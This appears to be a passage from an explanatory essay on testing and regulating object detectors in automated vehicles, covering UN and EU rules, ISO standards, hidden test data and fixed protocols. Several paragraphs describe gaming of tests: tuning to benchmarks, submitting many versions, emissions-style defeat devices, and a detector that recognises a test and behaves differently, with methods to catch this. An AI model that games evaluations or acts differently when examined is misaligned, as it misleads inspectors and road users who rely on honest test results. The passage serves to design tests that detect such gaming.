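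An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires systems that drive at up to 60 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 46 m. A detector could meet this requirement while placing every vehicle it detects 2 m too far away.

The EU type-approval regulation cited earlier for its deceleration figure specifies which collisions a vehicle has to avoid. The EU's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy and representative test data for high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply these duties directly to vehicles under type approval. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), described vehicle testing as a black-box exercise that needed adapting to AI. It also raised the concern that systems trained on American or Chinese data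 might be unreliable on European roads.

Two international standards deal with perception more closely. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misjudging distance in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. Both describe how to derive safety requirements and gather evidence, but they leave the developer to set a detector's numerical limits. NVIDIA had the German testing company TÜV Rheinland assess its planning for a driverless system against these standards. Such an assessment can establish that a company has a sound plan for testing its detector, but it does not measure how often the detector misjudges a truck's position.

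No regulator or standard seems to set a coverage or distance threshold. Liao and colleagues leave a reasonable threshold for deployment to future work, so for now a developer who adopts the coverage rule also chooses the pass mark.

### Making a test harder to arrange

Testing on data that the developer never sees guards against tuning. Academic benchmarks can do this easily because every entrant uses the same recordings. But a carmaker's detector works with that carmaker's cameras and lidar in their particular positions, so an independent tester would have to record new data with the carmaker's vehicle. Hidden data also become less useful with each test, because every score reveals something about them, and a developer who submits 20 versions can still pick one that scored well by chance. The tester therefore has to limit the number of attempts and keep recording new data. Keeping the data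 hidden also makes it harder for the developer to find out what went wrong.

Fixing the protocol before the test takes less work. The developer writes down the range, the label policy, the thresholds and the number of attempts, and deposits the document with somebody else. Hoss's checklist would serve as a template, though Hoss concedes that it leaves some details unclear even when completed. A fixed protocol is also rigid. A tester may discover only during the analysis that a class has no objects in range, and keeping to the plan would then produce a meaningless zero. A reasonable compromise is to allow late changes but publish both sets of results, as Liao and colleagues did for the roadside and ego views.

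The choice of recordings also needs checking. *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes a framework that the university and the self-driving company Wayve developed to check whether the data include the conditions a vehicle will probably meet, in realistic proportions. A car that isn't designed for snow but will operate in London, for example, needs some snow in its test data. Developers may justify gaps instead of filling them, so the result depends on how sceptical the reviewer is.

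A second team can relabel a random sample of objects without seeing the detector's boxes. If each team is typically off by 10 cm, about 400 objects are enough to reveal a consistent difference of 2 cm between them. But this comparison can't reveal a bias that both teams share, for instance because both rely on the same sparse lidar points. Physically measuring the objects' positions would reveal it, but that is mostly practical on a test track, where conditions are least like ordinary traffic.

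Varying a test makes it harder to tune for. Topan and colleagues' example requirements include one that a car's emergency braking pass every variation of a standard crash-avoidance scenario, plus additional random changes to it. This takes more test runs, and people may dispute whether a failure under an odd combination of speed and angle was realistic.

The remedy for defeat devices in emissions testing was to measure on the road as well as in the laboratory. Emissions rules also address the devices by name, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R154* (2026) lists a proposal to carry provisions on "Manipulation Devices and Strategies" over into another regulation. Checking a detector in service is harder than checking an exhaust because a car in traffic has no ground truth, but the car does get closer to most of the things it detects. If it places a parked van at 42 m and later, closer frames show that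 the van was at 40 m, the developer can calculate the error. This works well for stationary objects and less well for moving ones. It also requires the car to store its boxes along with the sensor data, which is expensive and raises privacy problems. The method finds an error only after any harm from it has happened.

Topan and colleagues replay recorded drives through their simulator, with the same software and sensor inputs, and treat any difference from what happened on the road as a flaw in the simulator. An inspector could also check a detector this way. If identical inputs produce clearly different boxes in the laboratory than on the road, the software may be behaving differently because it is in the laboratory. The replay would miss a detector that recognises a test from the images, because the images would be the same both times. To catch such a detector, the inspector would have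 to compare its error rate in official tests with its error rate on drives that the developer didn't know anyone would examine.
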